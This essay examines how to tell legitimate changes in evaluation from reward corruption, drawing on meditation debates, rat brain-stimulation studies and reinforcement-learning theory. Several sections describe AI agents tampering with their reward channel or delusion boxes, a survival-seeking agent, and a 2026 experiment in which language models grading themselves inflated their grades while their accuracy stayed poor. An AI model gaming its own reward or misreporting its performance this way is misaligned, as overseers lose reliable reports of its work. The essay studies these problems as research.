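# Criteria for telling legitimate evaluative change from reward corruption

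## What it means to corrupt one's own evaluations

People can change how good or bad things feel to them. Therapy can relieve a terror of spiders, years of listening can help someone hear what is good in jazz, and drugs, brain electrodes and long meditation practice can change much more. Some of these changes look like growth, while others look like tampering with the sense a person uses to judge how things are going. The result of such tampering can be called reward corruption, which is a mismatch, whatever its cause, between the evaluation an agent registers and the evaluation the situation merits. Reinforcement-learning researchers have a formal version of the same idea. A change in someone's reactions is legitimate if it does not amount to corruption.

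Legitimate evaluative change is especially hard to tell from reward corruption in the case of meditation. Some practitioners claim to have ended most of their suffering, and some onlookers suspect that they have only disabled the signal that something is wrong.

### The quarrel over "Kenshō"

In *Kenshō*, posted in January 2018 on the rationality forum LessWrong, a writer called Valentine said he had experienced enlightenment the previous September. The title is a Zen word for a moment of understanding that makes the path clear without completing it. He wrote that part of what he had seen was that everything is fundamentally okay, including worry, pain and somebody's death. Many readers took this to mean either that nothing matters or that an enlightened person feels good whatever happens. Valentine rejected both readings. He said he meant the phrase as an instruction to look, and that a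 reader who treated it as a proposition to think about would miss what he meant.

Commenters on the post discussed a study by Jeffery Martin, who had interviewed people claiming something like awakening. Martin's neutral term for their condition is persistent non-symbolic experience (PNSE), which he reserves for conditions that last at least a year. One commenter found the study disturbing because participants reported deep peace while people around them saw stress, and some had lost their memory for appointments and any sense of making decisions. The commenter concluded, "This is not enlightenment, it is wireheading," but applied this only to PNSE as Martin described it and explicitly left open whether it was true of what Valentine was trying to convey.

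Several people agreed, for different reasons. One had read many reports by people claiming enlightenment and noticed that the writers all professed better emotional skills, which their writing did not show. Another suspected that enlightenment might be wireheading but thought the clarity that comes with meditation plainly was not, and was put off by the "everything is okay" passage. A third looked up Martin and found that he had written glowingly about PNSE elsewhere and had founded organisations to study it. Someone replied that Martin had not tried to reach the condition himself until 2010, after the research, and that being in it had biased him in its favour. Another person answered, "Wireheading does that." But this answer assumes that the change in his view was a corruption, when someone who values a thing more after trying it may have either lost his judgement or learned something.

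Elsewhere in the discussion of *Kenshō*, Valentine wrote that he was "basically not suffering" and that he saw other people's suffering far more clearly than before. He also said he had caught himself running unconscious social strategies that hurt people he cared about, and had mended a relationship with a former partner as a result. If all that is true, the change does not sound much like an anaesthetic, because it gave him more information about his life, some of it unwelcome. The sceptics complained that he was the only witness. They wanted to see something good he had done that they could judge for themselves, and he thought that in asking for this they misunderstood what he was offering.

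The worry appears again, after the thread, in *Jonathan Claybrough's Shortform* (2023). Claybrough was practising meditation but remained wary that people who spend so much time inside meditation's models end up changing their minds for the worse. A reply, evidently from Valentine, conceded that he had written the 2018 post only four months after the insight, when it was "too new".

The disputants disagreed partly because they were talking about different conditions. Martin's subjects had been in theirs for a year or more, while Valentine had visited his a few times in four months. The word "wireheading" also had several meanings. In later discussions on the same forum, one meditator used it for the gross failure in which a heavy practitioner numbs himself until he is inert, and noted that another writer used it for a subtle effect of craving. A third person called music wireheading, but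 if the word covers both music and electrical stimulation of the brain, it is too broad to distinguish anything.

### What an evaluative response does

An evaluative response is a reaction that registers something as good or bad for the person who has it, such as pain, grief, guilt, delight or craving. A toothache, for example, signals that something is wrong with the tooth, motivates a call to the dentist, and feels miserable. These three features occur together so often that ordinary language has one word for all of them. But one can occur without the others, and most disputes about corrupted evaluation concern cases where this happens.

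Pain is the case that meditators mention most. A practitioner who took questions on LessWrong in *Enlightenment AMA* (2025) reported that in awakened people, sensory inputs no longer coalesce into pain and instead feel like vibrations. On this account, the meditator still receives the sensory information and acts to protect the body, but no longer suffers. Nobody else can verify the reported experience, but an observer could check whether the person still protects their body, for example by going to the dentist.

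Losing a feeling can also look like damage. A commenter on *Kenshō* quoted a magazine report on the work of Willoughby Britton, who studies the harms of meditation. The report described a parent of two small children who, after meditating, still kissed them and got them ready for bed but felt nothing for them. The parent knew what the children needed and did it, so nothing had changed by a standard based only on information and behaviour. Yet the parent compared the condition to being dead. A change is therefore not always harmless when it affects only feeling, because the feeling may be what the situation merited.

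### The rat and the lever

The image behind the word "wireheading" comes from a 1954 experiment. In *Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation of Septal Area and Other Regions of Rat Brain*, James Olds and Peter Milner placed electrodes in the brains of fifteen rats and put each rat in a box with a lever that, when pressed, sent a small electric current through its brain. They then measured how much of its time each rat spent pressing the lever, first with the current on and later with it off.

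How much the rats pressed the lever depended heavily on where the electrode was placed. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region near the middle of the forebrain, spent between 75 and 92 percent of their time pressing while the current was on and less than 22 percent while it was off. Several rats with electrodes in other places scored at or near zero, which is good evidence that neither the lever itself nor electricity as such was the attraction.

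The septal rats got no food, water or company for pressing the lever. The stimulation motivated them as an evaluative response would, but without informing them. They behaved as if something very good were happening, when nothing good was happening apart from the current. Whether it also felt wonderful is an inference, since the experiment measured lever pressing, and Olds and Milner were careful to write of reinforcement.

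Science fiction took up the idea, especially in Larry Niven's stories about people who run a current into the brain's pleasure centre, and "wirehead" came to mean anyone who does the equivalent. *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay in defence of the practice, defines wireheads as beings who have changed their reward architecture to be happy all the time. It also criticises the concept as a "conversation stopper", which is fair. But the definition leaves out the disputed point of whether the happiness is merited, since someone's life could in principle merit constant happiness.

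Wireheading is better defined narrowly, as reward corruption that an agent brings about by acting on its own evaluative machinery instead of on the world. A stroke that leaves a patient euphoric about a ruined life corrupts the patient's evaluations, but it isn't wireheading because the patient didn't bring it about. Someone who works on their own evaluative machinery and ends up with more accurate reactions hasn't wireheaded either, however odd the method. Anyone who calls awakening wireheading therefore has to show both that the meditator reached it by working on their own evaluative machinery instead of on the world, and that the resulting evaluations are wrong. Few meditators would deny the first claim, and nearly all the difficulty lies in establishing the second.

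### What awakening is supposed to change

Awakening is the lasting change that contemplative traditions say ends or greatly reduces suffering. *Enlightenment AMA* gives one of the plainer accounts of it, from someone a couple of years past "stream entry", the traditional name for a first awakening. The practitioner describes a permanent cure for suffering, which a footnote qualifies as a reduction by one or more orders of magnitude. Awakening happens in stages, and the practitioner counted between five and eight so far. The change is not always permanent. The practitioner noted that the meditation teacher Daniel Ingram once lost his insights for a time during a severe illness.

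The state is less blissful than an outsider might expect. Anxiety and nearly all anger disappear, but sadness remains and is fully compatible with not suffering. Desire also disappears, leaving what the practitioner calls motivation. The example is a doctor who has treated countless cancer patients and works hard for every one of them, but long ago stopped suffering when one dies. Pleasure, at least in one sense of the word, disappears along with discomfort. The practitioner compares the change to throwing out most of one's belongings, so that the room at its messiest is less cluttered than it used to be at its tidiest.

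A doctor who stays calm when a patient dies doesn't fit the popular picture of the wirehead, who is happy all the time. Her evaluations could still be corrupted, because feeling too little can be a mismatch just as feeling too much can. Whether they are depends on what a patient's death merits, which a description of her state doesn't settle. If it merits distress, her calm is a mismatch, but if it merits only sadness and effort, she is responding correctly and her anguished junior colleagues are not.

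Discussions of awakening often drift into discussions of jhana, which is different. Jhana is a temporary state of strong absorption, intensely pleasurable in its early forms, that a trained meditator enters during a session and leaves when it ends. Some people report reaching it after a few months of practice, while awakening is supposed to take years. *Enlightenment AMA* distinguishes altered states, which take effort to maintain, from altered traits, which take none. The practitioner compares an altered trait to a belief in gravity.

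Jhana looks more like the rat's lever than awakening does, because it delivers pleasure on demand when nothing good has happened to justify it. But it seems to lack the compulsion. Nick Cammarata, an AI researcher who has described the state in detail, ranks it far above sex yet often forgets that it is available. A practitioner in *Highlights From The Comments On Jhanas* reports that repeated practice makes intense pleasure "no big deal any more", so that the wish to have it all the time fades. Some readers do not believe these accounts, or suspect that meditators misremember a mildly pleasant state as a tremendous one. If the accounts are accurate, meditators feel overwhelming pleasure with little urge to repeat it, whereas Olds and Milner measured overwhelming motivation in rats whose feelings we can only guess at. An occasional hour of jhana need not distort anyone's judgement of the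 rest of the week, so it is a weak basis for claiming that awakening corrupts a person's evaluations.

### Two short answers that fail

Whether an evaluation is corrupt depends on how it relates to its object, so the way it came about cannot settle the matter alone, though it may be a reason for suspicion. A rule that counted every deliberate change to one's own reactions as corruption would cover stimulating one's reward system with an electrode, but it would also cover taking a music appreciation course in the hope of liking Bartók, or seeing a therapist about a fear of spaniels. A man who panics at the sight of a spaniel has a mismatched reaction before he does anything to change it, because spaniels do not merit panic. Therapy removes that corruption, and a rule that forbade it would leave the error in place.

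Under the opposite rule, no change is corruption if it feels good to the person who has undergone it. By this standard, therapy and education are not corruption, but neither is a pleasant current from the electrode. *The case for informed wireheading* (2017) contains a more careful version. An optometrist swaps lenses in front of a patient's eyes and asks each time whether the chart looks better or worse. A "neurometrist" could do the same with drugs, brain stimulation or implants, showing the subject the world with and without each adjustment and locking in whatever the subject prefers. Comparing both conditions is better than merely asking a contented person whether they are content. But if a patient prefers a lens that turns every E into an F, anyone else in the room can see the mistake by looking at the chart, and the neurometrist has no similar independent check. An adjustment that made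 everything seem excellent would win every comparison, even against seeing the world accurately.

### Five candidate tests

The complaints people made when arguing about *Kenshō* and its sequels each imply a criterion, and they work better than either rule. When people gave reasons, they cited the partner who noticed tension the meditator denied, and the forgotten appointments. They seldom objected to feeling good or to meditating on purpose. Under a follow-up post, one reader feared becoming unjustifiably certain of something and then being unable to back out. Someone asked the practitioner in *Enlightenment AMA* whether their earlier self would have felt all right about the change. The unease about "everything is okay" was basically a suspicion that some things are not okay.

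1. *World-tracking*: the person's responses still differ when the facts they evaluate differ.
2. *Competence*: the person can still remember, plan, learn, care for others and appreciate reasons, whether or not they now wish to.
3. *Reversibility*: the person could return to the earlier way of evaluating, having both the means to do it and the capacity to choose it.
4. *Prior endorsement*: the person as they were before the change would approve of it.
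5. *Fittingness*: the new reactions are more correct responses to their objects than the old ones were, as fear is correct towards danger, quite apart from whether they are useful or kind.

Fittingness is very close to the definition of corruption, because a fitting reaction is one the situation merits. But applying it requires knowing what the situation merits, and people disagree about that in cases such as the death of a patient or the okayness of everything. The other four criteria bear on corruption less directly, but they depend on facts that are easier to establish, such as what a partner saw or whether a memory test went badly.

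What a criterion can establish also depends on whether it is treated as necessary, sufficient, or evidence. If it is necessary, any change that fails it is corruption; if it is sufficient, any change that passes it is legitimate. If it is evidence, it only shifts the odds, and other evidence can outweigh it. People switch between these readings without noticing, which can lead to bad judgments. Suppose a widow cannot concentrate or plan for months after her husband's death. If competence is necessary for a legitimate change, her grief is a corruption, which is absurd. A man with an electrode that makes him delighted with his own bankruptcy might pass every test of memory and planning. If competence is sufficient, his delight is legitimate, even though the current causes it. If competence is only evidence, neither conclusion follows. Forgotten appointments are still a reason to worry about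 a meditator who reports perfect peace, but a good explanation could remove that worry.

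## Why feeling satisfied cannot show that nothing was corrupted

A corrupted peace would feel just as peaceful as a merited one. A meditator who keeps forgetting appointments might say that life has never felt better and that nobody else can know how it feels. Both claims may be true, but the dispute is about whether the feeling matches the situation. In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Researchers in the field have shown that, without further assumptions, the program can discover nothing about the accuracy of its rewards by looking only at the rewards.

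### A robot in the shower

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a house robot with a badly placed sensor. When the robot stands in the shower, the water short-circuits the sensor and the robot receives the maximum reward. A robot that maximises reward then has no reason to leave, even though nothing good has happened there.

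In the model, every state the robot can be in has a true reward, a number between 0 and 1 for how good that state is by the designers' standard. A corruption function turns the true reward into the observed reward, which is the number the robot receives. This function can differ from one state to the next. In the kitchen it might leave the reward unchanged, so that a true 0.8 is observed as 0.8, while in the shower it turns every reward into 1. A standard learning agent maximises the total of its observed rewards, so it will stand in the shower even if the true reward there is 0.

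For a person, the observed reward corresponds to the evaluation they register, and the true reward to the evaluation the situation merits. The model covers any mismatch between the two, whatever its cause. Everitt and colleagues also apply it to a boat-racing program that scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race, and to an agent that deliberately hijacks its own reward channel. Only the last of these cases is wireheading.

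Corruption is a harder problem than noise. A noisy sensor reads too high sometimes and too low at other times, so an agent can average out the errors over many readings. Averaging doesn't help with the shower, because it gives the same corrupted reading of 1 on every visit. Similarly, twenty years of contentment are no better evidence than one year if the same fault would produce contentment every time.

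### The mirror image

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 when it bakes a cake. It can't tell from these readings alone which one is corrupt. The natural explanation is that the shower's true reward is 0 and the cake reading is accurate, but the shower could really be worth 1 and baking only 0.2, with a fault in the kitchen turning 0.2 into 0.8.

| Hypothesis | True reward: shower | True reward: cake | Observed: shower | Observed: cake |
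|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt shower | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Corrupt cake | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

Everitt and colleagues show how to construct such a rival for any hypothesis. The rival replaces each true reward r with 1 − r and changes each corruption function so that it flips the number back before doing what it did previously. The two flips cancel, because 1 − (1 − r) is r, so every observation stays the same. The cake's true reward of 0.8 becomes 0.2, which the altered function flips back to 0.8. The shower's true reward of 0 becomes 1, and the robot still observes 1 there, because the shower's corruption function turns every reward into 1.

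A hypothesis and its mirror image therefore predict the same history of rewards, however long the robot runs. Someone who starts out thinking the corrupt-shower hypothesis is nine times as likely as the corrupt-cake hypothesis should still think so after a million showers.

Their No Free Lunch theorem measures the consequences by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than it would have if it had known the truth from the start. If the robot always showers, it loses 0.8 per step under the corrupt-shower hypothesis and nothing under the corrupt-cake hypothesis. If it always bakes, the losses are reversed. If it splits its time equally, it loses an average of 0.4 per step under either hypothesis. No other division can guarantee a smaller loss, because the losses under the two hypotheses always add up to 0.8, so the larger is at least 0.4.

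The theorem generalises the robot example. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst strategy. Even a highly intelligent agent with unlimited time can at best halve the worst strategy's worst-case regret, and the robot can do that by tossing a coin.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that the two hypotheses are equally plausible. Someone who knows about water and electronics would have excellent reason to suspect the shower, but the robot could not get that knowledge by studying its rewards. Everitt and colleagues do not find their result surprising, because observed reward has effectively no connection with true reward if any corruption at all is possible. They take the result as a reason to state precisely how the two are related.

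### Treating the feeling as evidence

A thoughtful meditator might say that they never sought calm for its own sake, and only take it as a sign that they now see things properly. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe an artificial agent that treats reward in a similar way, using it only to learn what is truly valuable. A principal, such as a chess judge, knows the true value of each outcome and issues a reward accordingly, but the agent may have tampered with the sensor that receives the reward.

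Everitt and Hutter prove that the change of attitude makes no difference without a further constraint. The agent still gives every action the same value as an ordinary reward-maximiser would, so it tampers just as readily. The 2017 paper has a similar result for agents that know corruption is rare. Even if only two states are corrupt and many states are good, an agent trying to maximise true reward can settle permanently in a corrupt one. With ten states that might be corrupt, its worst-case loss is 0.9 per step out of a possible 1.

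Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow an agent to take an action only if the rewards it expects to observe match those it would expect from its beliefs about what is valuable. In their example, seeing milk in the fridge should make me more confident that there is milk, but deciding to look should not. An agent that deludes itself looks inside while holding a picture of milk in front of its eyes. Someone who takes up a practice knowing that everything will seem fine afterwards, whatever happens, is in a similar position. When everything does seem fine, they learn only that the practice has the effect they expected.

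The remedy rests on Everitt and Hutter's assumption that an agent's rewards are accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with them. This matters for meditation because contemplative traditions deny that the assumption holds for ordinary people.

### The mirror hypothesis about craving

After years of contemplative practice, a man may stay calm at news that would once have left him distraught. A sceptic thinks that the news merits distress and that his calm is corrupt, while a contemplative thinks that his earlier distress was corrupt and that he has now stopped overreacting. On either view, he would have felt distress before the practice and calm after it, so he cannot tell which is right by examining his feelings, however honestly. He may also have overreacted then and be underreacting now, which would feel the same to him.

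The contemplative's hypothesis is much older than the theorem. In *To Māgaṇḍiya*, a discourse from the Pali canon of early Buddhism, the wanderer Māgaṇḍiya calls the Buddha a "destroyer of growth" for teaching people to restrain their senses. The Buddha asks him to imagine a leper who enjoys scorching his sores over a pit of embers because the heat relieves the itching. If a doctor cured the leper and two strong men then dragged him back to the pit, he would struggle to get away. Māgaṇḍiya agrees that the fire was painful all along, and that the leper found it pleasant only because "his faculties were impaired". The Buddha replies that sensual pleasures are also painful, and that people in the grip of craving misperceive them as pleasant.

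The story is persuasive about lepers because its listeners already know what fire does to skin, and they didn't learn it from a leper's sensations. The Buddha needs other evidence about sensual pleasure. He says that indulgence increases craving, just as scorching makes the sores fouler, and that nobody has ever seen a king who enjoyed every luxury and was free from craving. If he is right, luxury does not cure craving. But it doesn't follow that the pleasures were painful, since a dinner can be good even if the person who ate it is hungry the next day. Whether craving also depends on a factual mistake is a question about fittingness.

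Later in the discourse, Māgaṇḍiya rubs his limbs and says that he is happy, healthy and free of affliction. The Buddha compares him to a man blind from birth who asks for a clean white cloth, receives a greasy rag from a swindler, and puts it on with delight. The blind man's delight is sincere, but it is no evidence about the cloth. This is a fair reply to Māgaṇḍiya, but a sceptic could say the same to a contented meditator.

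Another version of the hypothesis moves the scale's zero point without turning the scale upside down. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *In What Sense Is Life Suffering?* compares suffering to temperature. An Alaskan night at fifty below zero contains heat, because it is 228 degrees above absolute zero. On this view, even the best ordinary experiences contain some suffering, because nirvana is better still, and the point that people call neutral "was always fake". This would be a milder error than the leper's. If every reading is off by the same amount, people still rank their experiences correctly and have good reason to prefer a concert to a toothache, and they are wrong only about how far both fall short of nirvana.

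Some meditators make a more modest complaint that is easier to check. They say craving behaves like wireheading when someone with a bad tooth avoids even thinking about the dentist. This spares them some discomfort now but causes them much more later. An onlooker can verify this by waiting to see what happens to the tooth, without deciding what anything is ultimately worth.

### What could break the symmetry

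The tooth provides information that does not depend on the suspect feeling, and Everitt and colleagues show formally why this matters. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns a state's reward only while in that state. If the shower inflates its own reward, the robot never gets a reading that contradicts it. With what they call decoupled feedback, the robot can also learn about a state while in a different one, for instance by asking a human in the kitchen whether showering is useful.

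Outside information helps only if enough of it is accurate. Designers may be able to guarantee that some states are safe from corruption, such as when the robot is back in the laboratory, and that at most q of the remaining states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that the robot can learn every true reward in finite time if it can observe each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, which is enough for the accurate readings to outnumber the corrupt ones. The proof also requires that the robot never gets stuck, so that it can reach all these states.

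The man who now stays calm has two views of bad news, one from his earlier self and one from his present self. If one of them may be corrupt, q is 1 and he needs at least three views. Comparing only these two can't settle the matter, because they disagree and there is no third view to break the tie. He could ask his wife, his brother and an old friend.

But a vote works only if most of the voters are reliable, and the mirror hypothesis about craving implies that most of them are not. If nearly everyone craves, the wife, the brother and the friend may all share the distortion that the man has escaped, and their agreement proves little. Agreement among serene meditators in a monastery also proves little if the practice itself corrupts them. Everitt and colleagues note that their impossibility result applies again in this setting. Without limits on corruption, an agent cannot distinguish a world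 with no corruption from one in which every source is corrupt in a consistent way.

The problem is usually less serious than that, because people learn their values from many sources. Everitt and colleagues point out that these include pleasure and pain, watching other people act, stories, and parents' judgements about situations. If an electrode made a man delighted with his own bankruptcy, every source except his own pleasure would contradict that delight. By contrast, someone who thinks that grief involves less suffering than most people suppose can find parents and stories on both sides.

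We can read the five criteria as attempts to supply what the theorem requires. Competence gives fairly safe outside information, since a missed appointment is in the diary whatever anyone feels about it, but this information bears only indirectly on whether the feelings are merited. Relying on prior endorsement means treating the earlier self as a safe vantage point, which the contemplative disputes. Reversibility corresponds to the condition that the robot never gets stuck. A person who can go back can at least compare the two states again, even if the comparison doesn't settle which to trust.

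The world-tracking criterion would detect the corruption in the shower, where the reading is 1 regardless of the facts. It would miss the corruption in the kitchen under the corrupt-cake hypothesis, where the readings are inverted but still change whenever the facts do. Fittingness is a direct claim about the true reward, so anyone who could apply it with confidence would not need the other four criteria.

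An agent with no outside information can still hedge. Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing at random among the many states with high observed reward instead of going to the highest one. If good states are common and at most one state in a thousand is corrupt, the long-run loss is no more than about 6 percent of the maximum. This is a reason not to commit entirely to whichever condition feels best. That advice is hard to follow with awakening, which is supposed to be permanent and to affect everything else a person does.

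### Two experiments with language models

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) produced a real case in which the reward signal diverged from performance on the task. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three arrangements. In the control arrangement, an external score set the model's reward. In the "honest" arrangement, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect its reward. In the "selfgrade" arrangement, the model's own grade was its reward.

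The gap was widest in summarisation. When Llama's own grades set its reward, the reward rose to nearly 1 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With an external score, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average self-assigned grade minus average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grades set the reward and about 0.55 when they did not. So the models overrated their summaries even when their grades didn't affect the reward, and control over the reward added roughly 0.37. On film reviews, where an answer is plainly right or wrong, inflation was only about 0.20 when the grades set the reward.

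Mistral still got about 75 percent of its sums right while overrating its work, so inflated grades need not mean that the work has collapsed. A person who is doing well at work could also be overrating how well things are going. The experiment used small models on simple tasks, and its accuracy score for summaries measured overlap with a reference summary, which is only a rough guide to quality. Although the experiment shows nothing about meditators, it does show that an agent's own grades can become nearly perfect while its work stays poor. Africa and Ting could see this only because they had a score that the models did not control.

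Even conclusive outside information helps only someone who accepts it as readily when it clears a source as when it incriminates one. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, gave language models the record of a game in which one of two options pays a point. After four rounds, either the payouts might have swapped or the scorekeeper might have started reporting the opposite of every result, and the record alone could not show which. Nik Khah then added one verified result, which settled whether the scorekeeper was lying. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, identified every lying scorekeeper, but it accused an honest one in 38 percent of the cases where nothing had changed.

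The models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so they might do better if they could reason first. People can make the same kind of mistake for other reasons. For example, someone convinced that awakening is wireheading may count every forgotten appointment against a meditator but give no credit for mending a friendship.

### What "true reward" could mean for a person

The robot has a true reward function because its designers wanted something from it, in this case a cake, and they can check the kitchen to see whether they got it. Human beings have no agreed specification, so if the model is to apply to people, something else has to define their true reward and provide a way to check whether they have achieved it.

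Perhaps some things are good or bad for a person whatever anyone feels about them, which would provide a standard that doesn't depend on satisfaction. If loving one's children is good in this way, the meditating parent who felt nothing for theirs had lost something, even if the numbness had been pleasant. This view also removes some of the mirror images from serious consideration, such as the hypothesis that love is worthless and cruelty excellent. But people who agree that a death is objectively bad can still disagree about whether it merits anguish or only sadness, which is the point at issue with awakening.

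The standard might instead be what the person would value if they knew all the relevant facts and thought clearly. This works well for the bankrupt man with the electrode, who would presumably be appalled if the current were switched off and he saw his accounts. It works less well for awakening, because the relevant facts may include what awakening is like, and anyone who knows that has already changed. A sceptic will say the change corrupted that person's judgment, while a practitioner will say that nobody else knows enough to judge. The same disagreement arises if the standard is whether the person later endorses the change.

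Biological function gives odd results as a general standard, although it looks more scientific. In *What if The Gift of Pain is true of mental suffering?*, an online discussion, one participant argues that people presumably have the capacity to suffer because it "facilitated our survival somehow", and asks how a meditator can be sure of not needing the message. For toothache, this is a good question with a checkable answer. But natural selection may favour alarms that go off too often, because fleeing from a shadow is less harmful than ignoring a leopard. A panic attack could then come from a system working as it evolved to and still be a false alarm. Biological function also includes reproduction, yet having no children does not make a contented celibate monk a case of reward corruption.

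Another participant in that discussion replies that suffering is an error signal, indicating something like a failed prediction, and that meditation does not really remove the capacity for it. If so, a meditator might suffer less because there are fewer errors to signal. But suffering would also decrease if the signal had been disabled, just as a smoke alarm is quiet both when there is no fire and when its battery is out. To tell which has happened, someone has to check for the errors themselves, and for much of mental suffering people disagree about what would count as an error.

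On another view, how life feels is the only thing that makes it good or bad for the person living it. True reward and observed reward are then the same number, so the corruption function has nothing to distort. Only then would feeling satisfied show that nothing was corrupted, at least for as long as the feeling lasted. Everitt and Hutter connect their agents to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers its user the most pleasant delusions but makes the user useless to the real world. They observe that a reward-maximiser would enter the machine, whereas an agent that cares about the state of the world would not. Anyone who would refuse to enter for their own sake, and not only out of duty to others, already believes that a life can be going worse than it feels.

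There may be no such thing as true reward. If so, the sceptic cannot call the meditator's calm corrupt, and the contemplative cannot call ordinary craving corrupt or claim that awakening corrects an error. A wife could still complain that her husband forgot to collect the children from school, but she would be objecting to how he treats his family, not to a fault in his evaluations.

It seems more plausible that only some reactions lack standards than that all do. Fear can be judged fairly clearly by whether there is danger, and bodily pain by whether there is injury, but there may be no exact amount of grief that a death merits. If so, some of a meditator's new reactions could be definitely corrupt and others definitely sound, with no fact of the matter about the rest.

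## Does the person still respond differently to different facts?

World-tracking is the test of whether a person's responses still differ when the facts do. It is often possible to find out whether someone's grief depends on a death at all, though perhaps nobody knows exactly how much grief the death merits. If a woman whose brother has died would feel just the same had he lived, she can learn nothing about him from her feelings. The test is attractive because a sceptic and a contemplative could agree on its result even if they disagree about what anything merits.

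Tracking the world, though, can mean either that the woman's beliefs stay accurate, so that she knows whether her brother is alive, or that her evaluative responses still vary with what happens to him. These usually go together, because feelings about a death depend on believing that it happened. But she could be wrong about whether he is alive and still have feelings that fit her belief, or she could know that he has died without that knowledge affecting her feelings as it should.

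### An agent that edits its own observations

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine an artificial agent with a "delusion box". Everything the world sends to the agent first passes through a program in this box. The program initially leaves every observation unchanged, but the agent can rewrite it to show itself anything it likes.

Whether an agent uses the box depends on what it is built to maximise. A goal-seeking agent aims at a certain sequence of observations, so it has the box display that sequence. A prediction-seeking agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation, so it has the box display something monotonous that it can always predict. Both agents stop observing the real environment, because the false observations replace the true ones. A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment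 as it can. It has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself.

The reinforcement-learning agent also uses the box, but it needs to falsify only its reward, which is between 0 and 1, and can leave its other observations intact. Ring and Orseau calculate that it will do so once it gives the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r), if not sooner, where r is the reward it expects without the box. An agent that expects 0.5 without the box switches by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 switches by the time it is about 91 percent sure. After that, its reward is 1 whatever happens. Ring and Orseau remark that, unlike a human drug user, it can still reason and take in information. It could know that the house was on fire and still receive the maximum reward.

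Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter or delete the agent's program. Under reasonable conditions, they argue, the reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. In the special case they work through, it even receives information about its true reward, but this makes no difference to the reward it registers. Such an agent would have a good reason to put out the fire, since the fire could destroy it, and an onlooker might mistake this for concern about the house. Similarly, the bankrupt man with the electrode might study his accounts closely just to make sure that he can pay for the electricity.

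Accurate beliefs do not show that someone's evaluations are sound. Nor does sensible behaviour, if the person behaves that way only to protect a feeling that never changes.

### Nozick's machine

The experience machine has the opposite fault. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined that neuropsychologists could stimulate someone's brain so that they felt they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their head. The person's feelings can vary normally with what seems to be happening. If the programme includes a bad review, the would-be novelist is hurt, and if the new friend sends flowers, she is pleased. But if her real brother dies, she feels nothing, because she doesn't know.

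She would therefore pass a test that checked only whether her feelings fit her beliefs, but checking the beliefs themselves exposes the failure. Nozick thought that most people would refuse to plug in because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not merely experience it. His example also shows why the criterion has to mention the evaluated *facts*, since having highs and lows isn't enough.

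*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard's reply to the delusion box, proposes that an agent should value the world as its model represents it, rather than its observations. Someone who cares about his health and relationships can then foresee that the box would improve neither. This remedy depends on the agent's beliefs being accurate. Hibbard gives the example of a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

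Awakening looks very little like the experience machine. Some of Jeffery Martin's subjects may have been wrong about their own stress, but no one has claimed that they couldn't tell whether a relative had died. If awakening stops people from responding to facts, the more likely reason is that their feelings no longer depend on what they believe.

### Five events and four changes

The column headed "Before" shows a hypothetical woman's responses to five events. A negative number means the event feels bad to her, a positive number means it feels good, and zero means it feels neither good nor bad. The other columns show her responses after each of four possible changes to her evaluative machinery.

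| Event | Before | Add 5 to each | Halve each | Set all to +8 | Silence the insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bereavement | −9 | −4 | −4.5 | +8 | −9 |
| Insult | −4 | +1 | −2 | +8 | 0 |
| Dull hour | 0 | +5 | 0 | +8 | 0 |
| Good meal | +3 | +8 | +1.5 | +8 | +3 |
| Child's success | +8 | +13 | +4 | +8 | +8 |

Setting everything to +8 is the clearest failure. Five events make ten pairs, and she no longer responds differently to the two events in any pair. Many readers of *Kenshō* feared that "everything is okay" meant roughly this. An onlooker could still miss the change until they see her respond to something bad, because her response to her child's success is the same as before.

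Adding 5 to every response passes the test perfectly, because all ten pairs stay in order and every gap stays the same size. Yet the insult now feels mildly good, and bereavement feels only as bad as an insult used to. Most people would think that something had gone wrong, but testing for world-tracking cannot identify what, since it measures only the differences between responses, which have not changed. For the same reason, no evidence about tracking could settle whether contemplatives are right that people put zero in the wrong place.

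Moving zero changes her decisions about whether to have more of something or to stop. It doesn't affect a choice between a good meal and a dull hour, because both gain the same 5. But suppose she is at a party where another guest insults her once an hour, and she could go home and sleep, which counts as 0 throughout. Before the change, each hour at the party was worth −4, so she left. Now each hour is worth +1, so she stays until the party ends.

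Halving her responses keeps all ten pairs in order but shrinks the distance from worst to best from 17 to 8.5. Whether this passes depends on how much of a difference the criterion requires, which its definition doesn't specify. If the tenfold reduction in suffering claimed in *Enlightenment AMA* took bereavement from −9 to −0.9 and an insult from −4 to −0.4, the order would stay the same, but the two would be only half a unit apart. A small enough gap is hard to notice, and a minor pleasure could easily outweigh it.

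A reduction that affects only the bad responses also changes which trade-offs she accepts. Before the reduction, she would have refused a good meal that came with an insult, because −4 and +3 make −1. With the insult at −0.4, the combination is worth +2.6 and she accepts it. Her responses to single events would still rank in the same order from worst to best.

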